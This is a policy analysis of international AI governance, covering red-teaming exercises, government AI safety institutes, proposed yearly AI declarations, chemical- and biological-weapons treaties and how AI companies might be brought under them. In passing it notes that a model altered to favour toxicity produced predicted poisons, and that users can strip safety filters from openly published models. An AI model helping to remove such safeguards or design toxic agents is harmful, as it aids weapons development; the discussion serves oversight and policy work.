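Workshop participants proposed joint red-teaming to address the problem of checking. In these exercises, people from several organisations try to make a model do something harmful. The experts need not be programmers, since a biologist can judge whether an answer about viruses is dangerous. Governments have experience with similar exercises in computer security. In 2022, more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries took part in Locked Shields, an annual cyber defence exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre.

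Secrecy rules hinder these measures where the danger is greatest. American export law restricts sharing some weapons-related information with foreigners, so many companies test their models only with information the law does not control. The same restrictions limit another of the workshop's proposals, that companies share collections of requests their models should refuse.

The measure with the clearest institutional backing is the international network of government AI safety and security institutes. It held its founding meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, Kenya and Singapore, but not China. According to Wilkinson and colleagues, the institutes work together on benchmarks and joint tests, and their agreements with frontier developers give them access that other bodies lack. The network has produced shared methods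 and some shared results, but it does not inspect anyone. Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to give the institutes a formal role in responding to crises, which would require more money and clearer authority.

The network builds confidence mainly among countries that already trust one another. Bringing in Chinese testers would be more valuable and much harder. The two sides could begin by separately running the same tests on openly available models and comparing scores, which would expose no company's secrets.

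Companies can also report through the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, an international scheme that grew out of talks among the G7 countries. They voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they manage risks, which makes their answers easier to compare than system cards but no easier to verify.

Labels showing where content came from would serve a narrower purpose. In March 2022, a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Governments could promise to label any AI-made images they use in diplomacy and to attach a secure record of origin to real ones. However, a government that wants to deceive will not label its fakes, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks.

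### What governments say they would accept

Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reports how officials rated ten measures. At a workshop that May, delegates from every UN regional group scored each measure from 1 to 4 on how politically acceptable it was and how much good it would do. The table gives some of the average scores.

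| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to write a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for the riskiest uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
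| UN expert group on confidence-building for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The delegates found a national strategy, which commits a government to very little, the most acceptable measure. They thought agreed principles for the riskiest uses would do the most good but found them somewhat less acceptable, perhaps because these might become political commitments. Talks between armed forces scored well for both usefulness and acceptability. The new bodies scored worst, though Puscas notes that some small delegations may have marked them down only because they had no staff to send to another forum. The group was too small to represent all governments, and many of the scores differ only slightly.

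### A yearly AI report

None of these proposals is a regular declaration by governments. The biological treaty's forms could serve as a model for one, and the table sketches a yearly AI report with five headings.

| Heading | What a government would report | What outsiders could check | What it would be reluctant to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large data centres | Location, owner, power supply, number and type of AI chips | Location and rough size, from satellite images and electricity use | Exact chip numbers, military sites, smuggled chips |
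| Frontier training runs | Developer, dates and approximate training compute above an agreed threshold | Whether the declared data centres could have done the work | Secret models, training methods, how far ahead or behind it is |
| Serious incidents | What happened, the likely cause and what changed afterwards | Incidents that harmed outsiders or reached the press | Failures inside companies or armed forces, and flaws that attackers could still use |
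| Military programmes | Purpose, responsible office, testing procedures, rules on human control | Published budgets and contracts, and the visible behaviour of drones | Performance, weaknesses and plans for use |
| Legislation | Laws, regulators and penalties | Almost everything | Little, except weak enforcement |

Governments can learn more by comparing declarations under different headings than by reading each one alone. Suppose a country declares three data centres with 100,000 chips each, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40% utilisation. In a year the chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the country reports training runs that add up to 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, these account for about a tenth of that capacity. The rest may have gone to answering customers' questions, to smaller training runs or to a large run that the government left out. Other governments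 would have reason to ask how it was used, but they would have no evidence of cheating.

The comparison reveals more when the declared capacity is too small for the reported training. If the country had declared only one data centre with 10,000 of these chips, its capacity for the year would be about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a third of the computing it reported using for training. It must then have rented computing abroad, used better chips than it declared or omitted a data centre. This test would catch mistakes more often than deliberate deception, because a careful government could make its false figures agree.

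The incident form would need the most drafting. States use the biological form to report unusual outbreaks, but nobody yet knows which AI failures are unusual. Negotiators could start with a short list of reportable incidents, such as deaths, the theft of a frontier model's weights or a model acting outside its developer's control. Urgent cases would still need a hotline, because a report filed months later would come too late to help contain an accident.

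A government is unlikely to share more about its military programmes than a description of their procedures. Shoker and colleagues suggest that it could name the office that must approve worrying capabilities, which reveals almost nothing about the capabilities themselves. Foreign governments would then at least know whom to contact.

#### Who would send it?

About 60% of the biological treaty's members sent a report in 2024. The number of reports would matter less for AI because the United States and China have most of the computing power. Good reports from those two countries would cover most of it, and even a hundred forms marked "nothing to declare" would add very little.

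Those two countries could certainly handle the paperwork. Even for the biological reports, UNIDIR's experts saw unwillingness as a larger and more persistent problem than a lack of staff. For AI, unwillingness would be nearly the only problem at first. Each government would want to see the other's report before finishing its own, so they might have to exchange reports on the same day. Both would also need figures from their companies, which would probably require a domestic reporting law.

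#### Who would read it, and could the public?

Officials rarely read one another's biological reports, but American and Chinese intelligence agencies would surely read each other's AI reports closely. Other countries might not have anyone who could assess the AI reports. A small technical staff with authority to compare the reports, ask questions and publish a summary would solve much of this problem.

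Governments let only other treaty members read most of their biological reports. AI reports could be more open, at least in their sections on laws and large data centres, because laws are already public and large data centres are hard to hide. Publishing those sections would let journalists and researchers look for omissions, including in countries whose governments say little to one another. Publishing incident reports, however, might show attackers a flaw that companies had not fixed. Other industries handle this by removing names or sending details to a trusted third party, and an AI report could put such details in a confidential annex.

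#### What would happen to a false one?

Confidence-building measures would probably not do much for AI, at least at first. The Soviet Union filed reports under the biological weapons treaty while it was making biological weapons. According to an article in Lawfare, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still when no agreed rules define what counts as a violation. Both conditions apply to most AI research.

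Hiding a data centre would be much riskier than hiding a training run inside a declared one. A government that concealed an incident would depend on everyone involved staying quiet. A false report might still help investigators later, as with Syria's declaration.

Many wrong reports would be honest mistakes, as they are in the biological weapons system, so governments would need a routine way to ask for corrections before anyone made an accusation. Governments that have reported for years may also find it hard to stop, because UNIDIR's experts observed that other countries react sternly when one abruptly abandons a long-standing voluntary practice.

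### A step towards binding rules, or a substitute for them?

In talks on autonomous weapons, governments already disagree about how confidence-building measures should relate to binding rules. Ten countries, including Argentina and the Philippines, have proposed a binding protocol and insist that confidence-building measures should not replace it. Pakistan similarly argues that such measures make sense alongside binding rules. Türkiye prefers to start with the measures and proceed step by step. Britain has argued that a treaty could not adequately achieve what these measures do, and that they would be needed even if governments agreed on one.

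Advocates of confidence-building measures for AI hope to repeat the sequence seen in Europe during the Cold War, where voluntary measures came first and verifiable ones followed. Thirty-five countries agreed in 1975 to voluntarily exchange information about large military exercises. The 1986 Stockholm Document added verifiable measures, and the 1990 Vienna Document included on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information. Shoker and colleagues also value confidence-building measures because governments can change them quickly, which suits a technology whose abilities often become clear only after training.

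The obvious weakness of the European example is that governments accepted inspections as the Cold War was ending, when relations were improving for many other reasons. Competition between the United States and China over AI has been intensifying, and Wilkinson and colleagues think it makes enforceable agreements politically untenable for both at present. The biological treaty is the less encouraging precedent, since nearly forty years of voluntary reports have not led to inspections. Confidence-building measures are also easy to discard, as the fate of the Geneva talks shows.

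In one respect, the danger of substitution seems greater for AI, because companies and governments can easily produce many system cards, strategies and statements of principle, each of which looks like progress. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a broad code of conduct could weaken momentum for more specific cooperation, and that principles a government openly ignores can damage the norm they were meant to support. Judging by the UNIDIR scores, officials would prefer the measures that commit them least.

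On the other hand, refusing to exchange information until a treaty is ready would leave both sides with no channel in the meantime, and there is little sign that a treaty is close. It is better to judge a measure by whether negotiators could reuse it in a treaty. An agreed definition of an incident, a tested method for estimating training compute or a list of data centres could go straight into a binding agreement, unlike a national strategy. Negotiators could also set a date by which members must decide whether to make the yearly report compulsory, though governments could still vote against it.

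A crisis might force the decision sooner. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, as American officials did with an amendment to the ozone treaty on HFC refrigerants, which they drafted years before governments adopted it in 2016. They also warn that a disaster does not guarantee cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued over where the virus had come from and competed for vaccines. After an AI disaster, they would probably argue over whose model was responsible, and years of incident reports and joint tests might give them some common facts to start from.

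## How could AI companies be brought under an international regime?

An AI treaty would bind the governments that joined it, and each would then have to pass laws to bind its own companies. Existing laws are limited. California and the European Union require developers of frontier models to publish how they manage severe risks, but neither specifically requires them to show an outside body whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon. Anthropic has said it wants rules that would also cover its rivals, and coverage of rivals was also one of the terms on which chemical manufacturers accepted inspectors.

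### How a treaty reaches a company

An AI treaty would bind OpenAI or Anthropic through an American law, just as the Chemical Weapons Convention binds British firms through the Chemical Weapons Act. It would not bind developers in countries that stayed outside the treaty, or in member countries that never passed the necessary law. Many members of the chemical treaty went years without passing such a law.

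The chemical and biological weapons treaties require governments to stop people on their territory from making these weapons, and a government might argue that this duty extends to regulating AI models that could help them. But both treaties define what they ban by its intended purpose, so they do not clearly cover a company that sells a general model for ordinary work. A government that wants to compel safeguards would therefore probably need new legislation.

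Under the law of war, states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, must legally review every new weapon, including those that use AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some lawyers think this covers weapons that private firms develop with state sponsorship or make for export. Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software that only advises commanders. The United States never ratified the protocol, and the duty would not apply to a civilian chatbot.

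### What the law requires now

California's SB-53 and parts of the EU's AI Act require frontier developers to publish a risk framework explaining how they assess and handle severe risks, according to an April 2026 Tech Policy Press article by Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech. New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties in 2027.

Sofi found that none of these laws specifically covers tests of whether a model can help with weapons. EU law probably comes closest, because it separately requires developers to assess serious risks, which they can hardly do without considering weapons. Elsewhere, companies largely decide for themselves which weapons to test for, what result should delay a release and which outsiders see the details. The independent audits in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary.

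AI companies test what their models can do in fields such as chemical weapons and explosives. Sofi describes an Anthropic job advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. The post required at least five years' experience in defence against either. The manager would design tests of what Anthropic's model Claude can do in these fields and respond when users' questions become more worrying. OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar post. Sofi compares these employees to treaty inspectors, except that they answer to a company's managers, who can overrule or dismiss them.

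In September 2026, Anthropic reported that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). This is evidence that the risk is more than theoretical, but outsiders know about these cases only because the company chose to disclose them.

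### Promises that companies have made and withdrawn

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's own framework for managing catastrophic risks. In earlier versions, the company promised to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a set level of capability. In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced that promise with public goals that the company calls ambitious but non-binding. It also added regular risk reports, outside expert review in high-risk cases and protection for whistleblowers.

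Anthropic explained that restraint by one company does not work unless its competitors match it. A company that stops training while others continue loses customers and eventually its influence over the technology, without making the world safer. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company did not feel "that it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

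This reasoning is coherent, but any of Anthropic's competitors could use it too. The company withdrew its promise because stopping would be expensive, which is the situation the promise was meant for. Nixon gave up weapons that his advisers saw little use for, but AI companies would lose their main business in a pause.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, replied that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should push for stronger regulation. The centre thought the company was doing less than that reasoning called for. Anthropic has since partly answered the criticism. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

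According to Coin Insider, the audits would apply to models above a threshold of training compute and cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared the scheme to American aircraft certification. He also wanted prompt reports of safety incidents and strict protection for model weights. The four audit areas do not include chemical weapons. This fits Sofi's complaint that companies concentrate on engineered pandemics and pay less systematic attention to chemical attacks, which are less destructive but easier to carry out.

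*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Amodei told the council in September, "We will slow down as much as necessary" to make sure that each new release is safe. Anthropic had withdrawn a similar-sounding promise seven months earlier. That policy tied a pause to defined levels of capability, while Amodei's statement lets the company decide how much slowing is necessary.

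### What the OPCW has done about AI

The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the most detailed study of AI under either weapons treaty. It is the report of a temporary group that Catharina Müller-Buschbaum chaired in 2025. The group's 15 members came from 14 countries and included people from the chemical and technology industries.

The group's main concern was the loss of a natural barrier. Making a nerve agent used to require skills that chemists learn mostly by practice, such as rescuing a reaction that has gone wrong or making it work on a larger scale. AI retrosynthesis tools, which work backwards from a desired molecule to simpler ingredients, can now suggest a route, the chemicals and the conditions for each step. Some are open to anyone, with little or no check on who uses them.

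Automation could remove more of the barrier to making complex molecules. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions over the internet and the provider's robots carry out the experiment. RAND researchers have identified 15 organisations that run cloud laboratories. In a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. Someone who combined these services with a planning tool could in principle have a complex molecule made without buying ingredients or touching equipment. Authorities that watch for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity.

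The group also cites a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed the settings of a commercial drug-discovery model so that it would design poisons. It produced tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. These predictions were still far from usable weapons, but the experiment shows that small changes can turn a model that avoids toxic molecules into one that generates them.

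Of the group's 16 recommendations, eight concern the OPCW's own use of AI, such as software to process declarations and simulations to train inspectors. Four bear directly on companies. The OPCW should:

- keep a list of companies and open-source projects that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, with special attention to tools the public can use without verification;
- form partnerships with AI developers, chemists and scientific journals;
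- draw up signs of misuse for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries or anonymous access for sensitive requests;
- follow the spread of automated laboratories, partly through exercises and regular contact with their developers.

The group also said that such companies could check a customer's identity and purpose before granting access to advanced functions, block attempts to design banned chemicals, and test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The OPCW later asked sellers of chemicals to do something similar in its know-your-customer guidelines.

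All of this depends on companies agreeing to help. The group acknowledged that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, and suggested that it contribute to certification standards. The list of warning signs has a gap, because usually only the tool's provider can see a user's queries. If the user downloads an open-source tool and runs it at home, nobody else sees them. National authorities could recognise an alarming pattern only if a company showed it to them, and the group did not propose requiring companies to do so.

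A subgroup of the OPCW's working group on AI discussed making developers more aware of obligations under the chemical weapons treaty and encouraging self-regulation, according to a meeting summary (OPCW, 2025). But developers have obligations only where national law creates them. Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain in *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* that the group left political questions to the Director-General and member states. Carrying out the group's recommendations will also take money and specialist staff, and in late November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its annual budget.

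#### Meetings with industry and with China

The OPCW began meeting AI experts before it set up the group. Ten outside experts attended a meeting in The Hague in April 2024, and participants came from IBM, Google DeepMind and Accenture, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a non-governmental organisation. Of the three, only Google DeepMind builds frontier models. That October, 190 people from 46 member countries, including chemical industry representatives, attended a conference on AI and the treaty in Rabat, Morocco. In June 2026, the OPCW's annual Seoul workshop on peaceful chemistry was devoted to AI for the first time, according to *AI reshapes future of chemistry as global experts gather in Seoul* (Indian Chemical News, 2026).

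China has taken an active part, hosting the working group's second meeting in Shanghai in June 2025. At a workshop in the city that month, Chinese vice-minister Zhang Yunming urged countries to exchange more information about new technologies under the treaty (MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025)). Another workshop, in Hangzhou in September 2026, drew nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. There, another vice-minister, Xie Yuansheng, offered to help develop shared AI tools for the treaty and to help poorer countries use them, according to Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026).

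The United States and the European Union paid for the working group's activities, so the OPCW had support from both sides of the AI competition. Cooperation was probably easier because the subject was chemistry and nobody proposed limiting anyone's models. The meetings have given AI specialists and weapons inspectors a chance to learn from each other, but no company has had to disclose anything as a result.

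### The biological treaty and the Security Council

The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable agency for companies to meet with. Most proposals for involving them have come from outside groups. *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks*, issued by the Geneva organisation INHR in December 2025, makes 20 proposals and grew out of a dialogue among Chinese, American and other experts. The UN disarmament office hosts the document on its meetings website.

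INHR wants governments to involve AI and biotechnology companies when they plan national rules, including standards for safety tests before a model is released. It also asks governments to consider mandates where competition stops companies from adopting good practices voluntarily. Anthropic cited much the same problem two months later when it dropped its promise to pause. Other proposals would have each country name an official contact point for AI and biological risks, and create a way for experts to advise the treaty's members on these risks.

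The endorsers included Tianjin University's biosecurity centre, St Petersburg State University and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Agreement among Chinese, Russian and American institutions is encouraging when their governments agree on little. But most of the recommendations they endorsed are for governments to "consider" or "explore" measures, and none of the leading AI developers endorsed them.

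On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The speakers due to brief it included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models (The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*). Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

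The biological weapons treaty already forbids its members to make such weapons by any method, so a new ban that only repeated this would change little. A new agreement could add something by requiring governments to make AI developers test their models and block dangerous help. The UN Security Council meeting on AI gave little sign that such an agreement was near. The United States rejected international controls on AI, while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

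### Sending weapons tests to an outside body

Sofi proposes requiring developers to submit their tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the expertise to judge them, rather than just describe them in a blog post. Developers would also need lasting, formal channels to institutions such as the OPCW, and the rules would have to cover the whole industry, since a company that takes safety seriously this year may not next year.

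The case for bringing AI companies under an international regime is that they and the OPCW each have knowledge the other lacks. The OPCW knows a great deal about chemical weapons, but it cannot make the companies show it what their models can do, and they have no duty to tell it. Someone who works at only one of these places could easily miss a danger. For instance, an AI company's testers might check whether a model gives instructions for making sarin but not think to ask about a route that avoids every chemical on the treaty's schedules.

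The national authorities that already handle chemical declarations offer a practical way to bring AI companies under an international regime. A law could require each developer to test whether a new frontier model can help with chemical weapons and send the results to a government institute. The institute could repeat some of the tests, then tell the OPCW what kinds of agent the developer tested for, how the model performed and what the developer changed. OPCW chemists who saw such summaries from several countries could point out a class of weapon that everyone had overlooked.

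Sharing test results safely with the OPCW would be a serious difficulty. A full record of how a model helped to plan a nerve agent would be useful to an attacker, and the OPCW's members include governments that others accuse of using chemical weapons. The secretariat could keep sensitive details from member states, as it does with some industrial information. Or it could receive only the methods and scores, but its chemists would then find it harder to tell whether a test was any good.

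The OPCW would also need people who understand AI, and its working group urged it to hire them. Its members could probably authorize it to receive these reports by a vote, without amending the treaty, as they did when they gave it the task of identifying who carried out chemical attacks in Syria. But such a vote could not compel companies to send the reports.

The biological weapons treaty has no body that could assess reports from AI companies on biological risks. Its small support unit cannot judge even the reports that governments send it. National institutes would have to assess the companies' reports, perhaps with a shared panel of experts of the kind INHR suggests.

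Disclosure would also not stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model. An outside body might read the test results and conclude that the safeguards were poor, but have no power to act. Amodei's June proposal goes further than Sofi's because it would let a government block the release. Sofi's would be easier to adopt, and a government would need the same test results to use the power to block releases.

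### Do the chemical industry's reasons apply to AI?

Trial inspections, protection for trade secrets, rules that applied equally to competitors, and the threat of losing exports all helped to win over chemical manufacturers. Only some of these conditions hold for AI companies.

Trial inspections are the easiest part of the chemical weapons precedent to copy. Several developers already let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models voluntarily, much as chemical companies volunteered their plants for mock inspections in the 1980s. No trial has yet involved testers from an international body or a rival country. A company could begin by giving a few OPCW chemists a week with a model to see whether they find dangerous answers that its own staff missed. This would not require a treaty, and the company would learn something useful even if no treaty followed.

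It looks possible to protect AI companies' secrets during tests of whether a model will help someone make weapons, but doubtful during some other checks. A tester can ask a model about nerve gas and read its answers, which reveals far less than a tour of a chemical plant. Inspectors may need access to the model's weights or code if a test requires altering the model, or if they want to know how the company trained it. Chemical companies had confidentiality rules that they had helped write and had seen work, but AI companies have no international equivalent.

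AI companies seem to want most of all for their rivals to face the same rules, which they currently do not. Kaplan explained dropping the pause by complaining about competitors. A treaty could in theory impose equal rules, but it would have to include China, and American opposition to international controls makes such a treaty unlikely for now.

Openly published models make it even harder to treat companies equally. Amodei argues that these models are riskier because they lack safeguards and their developers cannot recall them, but he says he has not called for a ban, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*. Suppose a law required every model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons. A company that runs its model on its own computers could comply by adding a filter. The publisher of an open model could add one too, but users could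 remove it, so regulators might not accept it. If they didn't, the first company could meet the rule with a week's work, while the second could not publish its model at all.

Amodei may be right about the risk, but his company sells access to closed models and would gain if open competitors faced tighter limits. In 1997, critics of the chemical treaty raised a similar suspicion about large manufacturers. But a rule that exempted open models would achieve little. The Decoder cites an AI Security Institute finding that open models were only a few months behind the frontier in cybersecurity.

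AI companies also face little threat of losing customers if their governments stay outside an agreement, because no AI agreement restricts trade with outsiders as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The EU's rules come closest, since they apply to any developer that offers its models in the EU, wherever it is based. A larger group of countries could agree to buy frontier AI services only from developers whose governments had joined a treaty, or make the supply of advanced chips depend on membership.

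Buyers would have to be willing to carry out the threat. A country that refused American chemicals in 1997 could usually find another supplier, but a country that refused the best American models today would put its own businesses at a disadvantage. The threat would be more credible if many countries with large markets made it together, and if good alternatives became available. The alternatives most likely to attract these buyers are Chinese, so the treaty would probably also need China's support.

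A ban on poison gas took nothing from chemical manufacturers' main business, but a limit on the size or ability of frontier models would restrict the product that AI companies compete to improve. The companies have much less to lose from a rule about testing whether models can help make weapons, because few customers want to make nerve agents. Such tests are therefore a more promising place to start than a cap on training if governments want the companies' support.

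### Should companies be in the negotiating room?

James Lewis, a technology specialist at CEPA, a research institute in Washington, thinks private-sector leaders should not join talks as equals of states. He expects each additional participant to make agreement harder, and outside organisations to turn negotiations into seminars. He would also hold the opening discussions outside the United Nations because he considers its membership too broad.

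Lewis doubts that governments should negotiate an AI treaty yet. They do not share a view of the danger the way American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and they do not understand AI well enough to set lasting thresholds. China might also join talks mainly to slow the United States down. Lewis regards AI as a technology that can improve weapons, not as a weapon itself, so for now he would rather amend existing agreements, such as the biological weapons treaty.

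Lewis objects to companies taking part as equals, and some of the argument is persuasive. Only a government can promise to punish a company or admit foreign inspectors, and a company with its own seat might use it to protect its sales. But the objection doesn't apply to an advisory role like that of chemical manufacturers, whose associations advised the governments that made the decisions. Lewis's point about thresholds is also a reason to consult companies, since they have most of the evidence that would help governments choose better thresholds.

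Leaving companies out is also risky, as the American drug industry's distrust of the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Governments can consult companies without giving them a place in the negotiations. SIPRI (2026) hosted a closed two-day dialogue that September on how states and industry could work together to keep military AI lawful. Closed meetings let company staff speak more freely, but outsiders cannot see who influenced whom.

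The opposite danger is that companies write the rules themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on a standards body for their industry, an idea from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to AFP's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. They also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, where leading developers share safety practices and discuss risks, including chemical and biological ones.

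An industry body could write technical standards faster than diplomats could, and its members know which tests are easy to cheat. But it could also choose standards that its founders already meet and newcomers cannot afford to meet. An industry may also ask for the final say on what counts as a trade secret, as drug companies did. AI companies also disagree with one another: Anthropic, for example, criticized OpenAI's perplexity proposal. Each company has reason to prefer the measure that restricts it least.

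Financial self-regulation in the United States has safeguards that a purely voluntary AI body would lack. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve the authority's rules. An AI body with compulsory membership and a public regulator overseeing it would be much harder for its founders to control. It would still be an American institution, so other governments would want their own experts to check its tests before relying on the results.

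Negotiators could protect themselves in similar ways by publishing what companies ask for, hearing from smaller developers and independent scientists as well as the largest firms, and having government testers try any method a company recommends. These precautions require officials who understand the technology. Governments without such officials will depend on the companies' advice wherever the companies sit.
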